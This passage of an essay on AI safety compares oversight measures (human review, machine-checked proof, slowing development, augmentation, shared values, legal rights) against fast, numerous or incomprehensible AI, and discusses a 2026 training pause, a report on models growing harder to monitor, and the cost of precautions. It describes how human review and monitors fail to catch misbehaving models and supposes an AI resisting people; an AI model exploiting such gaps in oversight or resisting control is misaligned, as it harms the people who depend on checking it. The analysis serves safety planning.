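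He thinks that aligning a true superintelligence well, if one did arrive, might require answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts. If there are, an AI might discover them and do what is right without our having to tell it. But he points out that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out in favour of a society of lizards, and most people would not accept that as a success.

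### Which measures would hold

The table compares six safety measures against AI that is much faster than people, AI that exists in huge numbers, and AI with ideas that people can't understand.

| Measure | Speed | Numbers | Comprehension gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Works only if the AI waits for reviewers | Covers only a sample | Fails |
| Machine-checked proof | Holds | Holds | Holds for properties that people can state |
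| Slowing development | Holds while the limit lasts | Holds if the limit covers copies | Holds only if development stops before the gap opens |
| Human augmentation | Helps if it arrives early enough | Helps little | Could close the gap if Deutsch is right |
| Shared values | Hold if the AI really has them | Hold if every copy keeps them | Might hold, but people couldn't check |
| Legal rights | Help little, because courts are slow | Help little, and copies complicate them | Help little, because people couldn't tell whether the AI was keeping its side |

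Human review is difficult even when people can understand the AI's decisions. In her later work, Aliman recommends that at least one person control the output of any AI tool in safety-critical settings, because she regards over-reliance on algorithms as one of the biggest threats to human existence. But if an AI makes a thousand decisions per second and a person needs a minute to review one, the person can check only one in 60,000. To have every decision checked, a hospital or power company would have to slow the AI to the reviewer's pace.

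Machine-checked proof does much better, because a program can check a proof without any insight. *ASI Safety* describes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof of their safety. In another, by David Dalrymple, researchers would build a detailed simulation of the world, state safety rules for it, and use a program to verify that an AI never broke them. The textbook describes both plans as far from complete.

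People would also have to write down what "safe" means, and they can only do so with concepts they have. Conitzer's ants might ask for a proof that no human will ever step on the nest. A checker could confirm that proof, and the humans could still build their anteater farm, which the ants lack the concepts to rule out.

Legal rights protect the AI more than they protect people, but they could still make people safer by giving a Type II AI less reason to fight. If each copy of an AI had a vote, though, the AI could win an election by copying itself, so legislators would have to decide whether copies count separately.

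Apart from proof, only slowing development and shared values would work well against both speed and numbers, and neither is easy to achieve. No measure in the table reliably protects people once a comprehension gap has opened. Planners who think such a gap is possible therefore have a reason to stop before it opens, while those who rule it out can hope to correct their mistakes later.

### Whether augmentation could arrive in time

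Eternal creativity counts human augmentation as a defence, and Deutsch's claim that technology can equalize speed and memory depends on it. Conitzer leaves augmentation out on purpose and assumes that our brains will stay roughly as they are.

Brain implants so far mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in normal speech. The implant helped her communicate, but it doesn't increase the number of ideas a person can keep in mind at once.

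Genetic changes would be even slower. Doctors don't know how to give a child a much larger working memory. Even if they did, a child born in 2027 wouldn't finish a doctorate until the early 2050s, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

A quicker option is to give people better tools. *ASI Safety* describes "cyborgism", in which people train to steer language models that have no goals of their own and use them for alignment research. This can start immediately and may make good researchers much more productive, but they still have to read and understand the results with unenhanced brains.

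AI might speed up research on augmentation, as it has sped up mathematics, but new brain implants would still need trials on people, which take years. If people wait to augment themselves until AI is beyond their understanding, they will have to let a system they can't check redesign their brains. To avoid this, they would need to develop augmentation while they could still judge the designs, and at the present pace that probably means slowing AI down first.

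### The delay of November 2026

Companies have started to slow down a little, though for other reasons. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

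None of this depends on a Type III AI. A thief using a stolen model is ordinary misuse, and a badly aligned model can do harm even if people could follow all of its thoughts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay containing the announcement, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. One of those choices is whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong. This safeguard only works if people can recognise the problem, which is a safe assumption for today's models but would be a poor one if a comprehension gap opened.

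The essay also proposes rules for legislators to enact, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit makes sense even if AI can only get faster. It would matter more if Bostrom is right that a fast superintelligence could build a qualitatively smarter one.

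In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people and other AIs catch a misbehaving model are weakening. This problem doesn't depend on Type III either, since people might easily understand an AI's hidden reasoning if they could see it. But if they can't see it, they also can't tell whether it has gone beyond what they could follow, so they could miss the arrival of a Type III AI.

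### The cost of being wrong

People who plan for a Type III AI that turns out to be impossible may give up benefits for nothing. *ASI Safety* mentions possible cures for cancer and cardiovascular disease. On the very generous assumption that a superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as someone built it, a one-year delay would allow about 60 million deaths, the number that occur each year.

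If the superintelligence might instead kill all eight billion of us, a one-year delay that lowered that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion) would, on average, save more lives than it lost. According to the textbook, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment plan, put the chance of catastrophe at between 10 and 90 percent. If he is right, even a small reduction would justify the wait. But a delay lowers the risk only if researchers use it well and less careful rivals don't catch up. The same calculation applies to an AI that is only very fast, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on the idea of a Type III AI.

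Planning for a Type III AI could also do harm in other ways. People who worry about an incomprehensible superintelligence may give too little attention to criminals and armies with ordinary AI. Aliman and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers had drastically understudied malicious design. And if the first Type II AI were a person much like us, treating it as an unknowable monster would be unjust and might give it a reason to resist.

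People who ignore the possibility of a Type III AI and are wrong may not find out until it is too late. Reviewers would keep approving plans that seemed fine to them, unable to notice that they had missed the important part.

On a simple comparison of the two mistakes, a precaution is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a comprehension gap, *r* is the share of the resulting harm that the precaution would prevent, *L* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. If *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 10 percent, the harm has to be more than a thousand times the cost. Even a sceptic might accept some cheap precautions on these terms. For example, developers could regularly test whether experts can learn what an AI has discovered, and refuse to rely on any safety argument that the experts can't follow.

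A permanent worldwide ban on large AI systems is much harder to justify this way, because it would sacrifice so much that whether it is worthwhile depends on *p*, and nobody has a good estimate of *p*. An enormous *L* is not enough to justify a ban, since the same argument would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined danger. A precaution also has to work, and most of those in the table would do little against a comprehension gap.

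The precautions that take little effort would be useful even if Deutsch is right that people can understand everything. If a safety argument would take three years to learn and an engineer has until Friday to decide whether to approve it, the engineer is in much the same position as someone who could never learn it.
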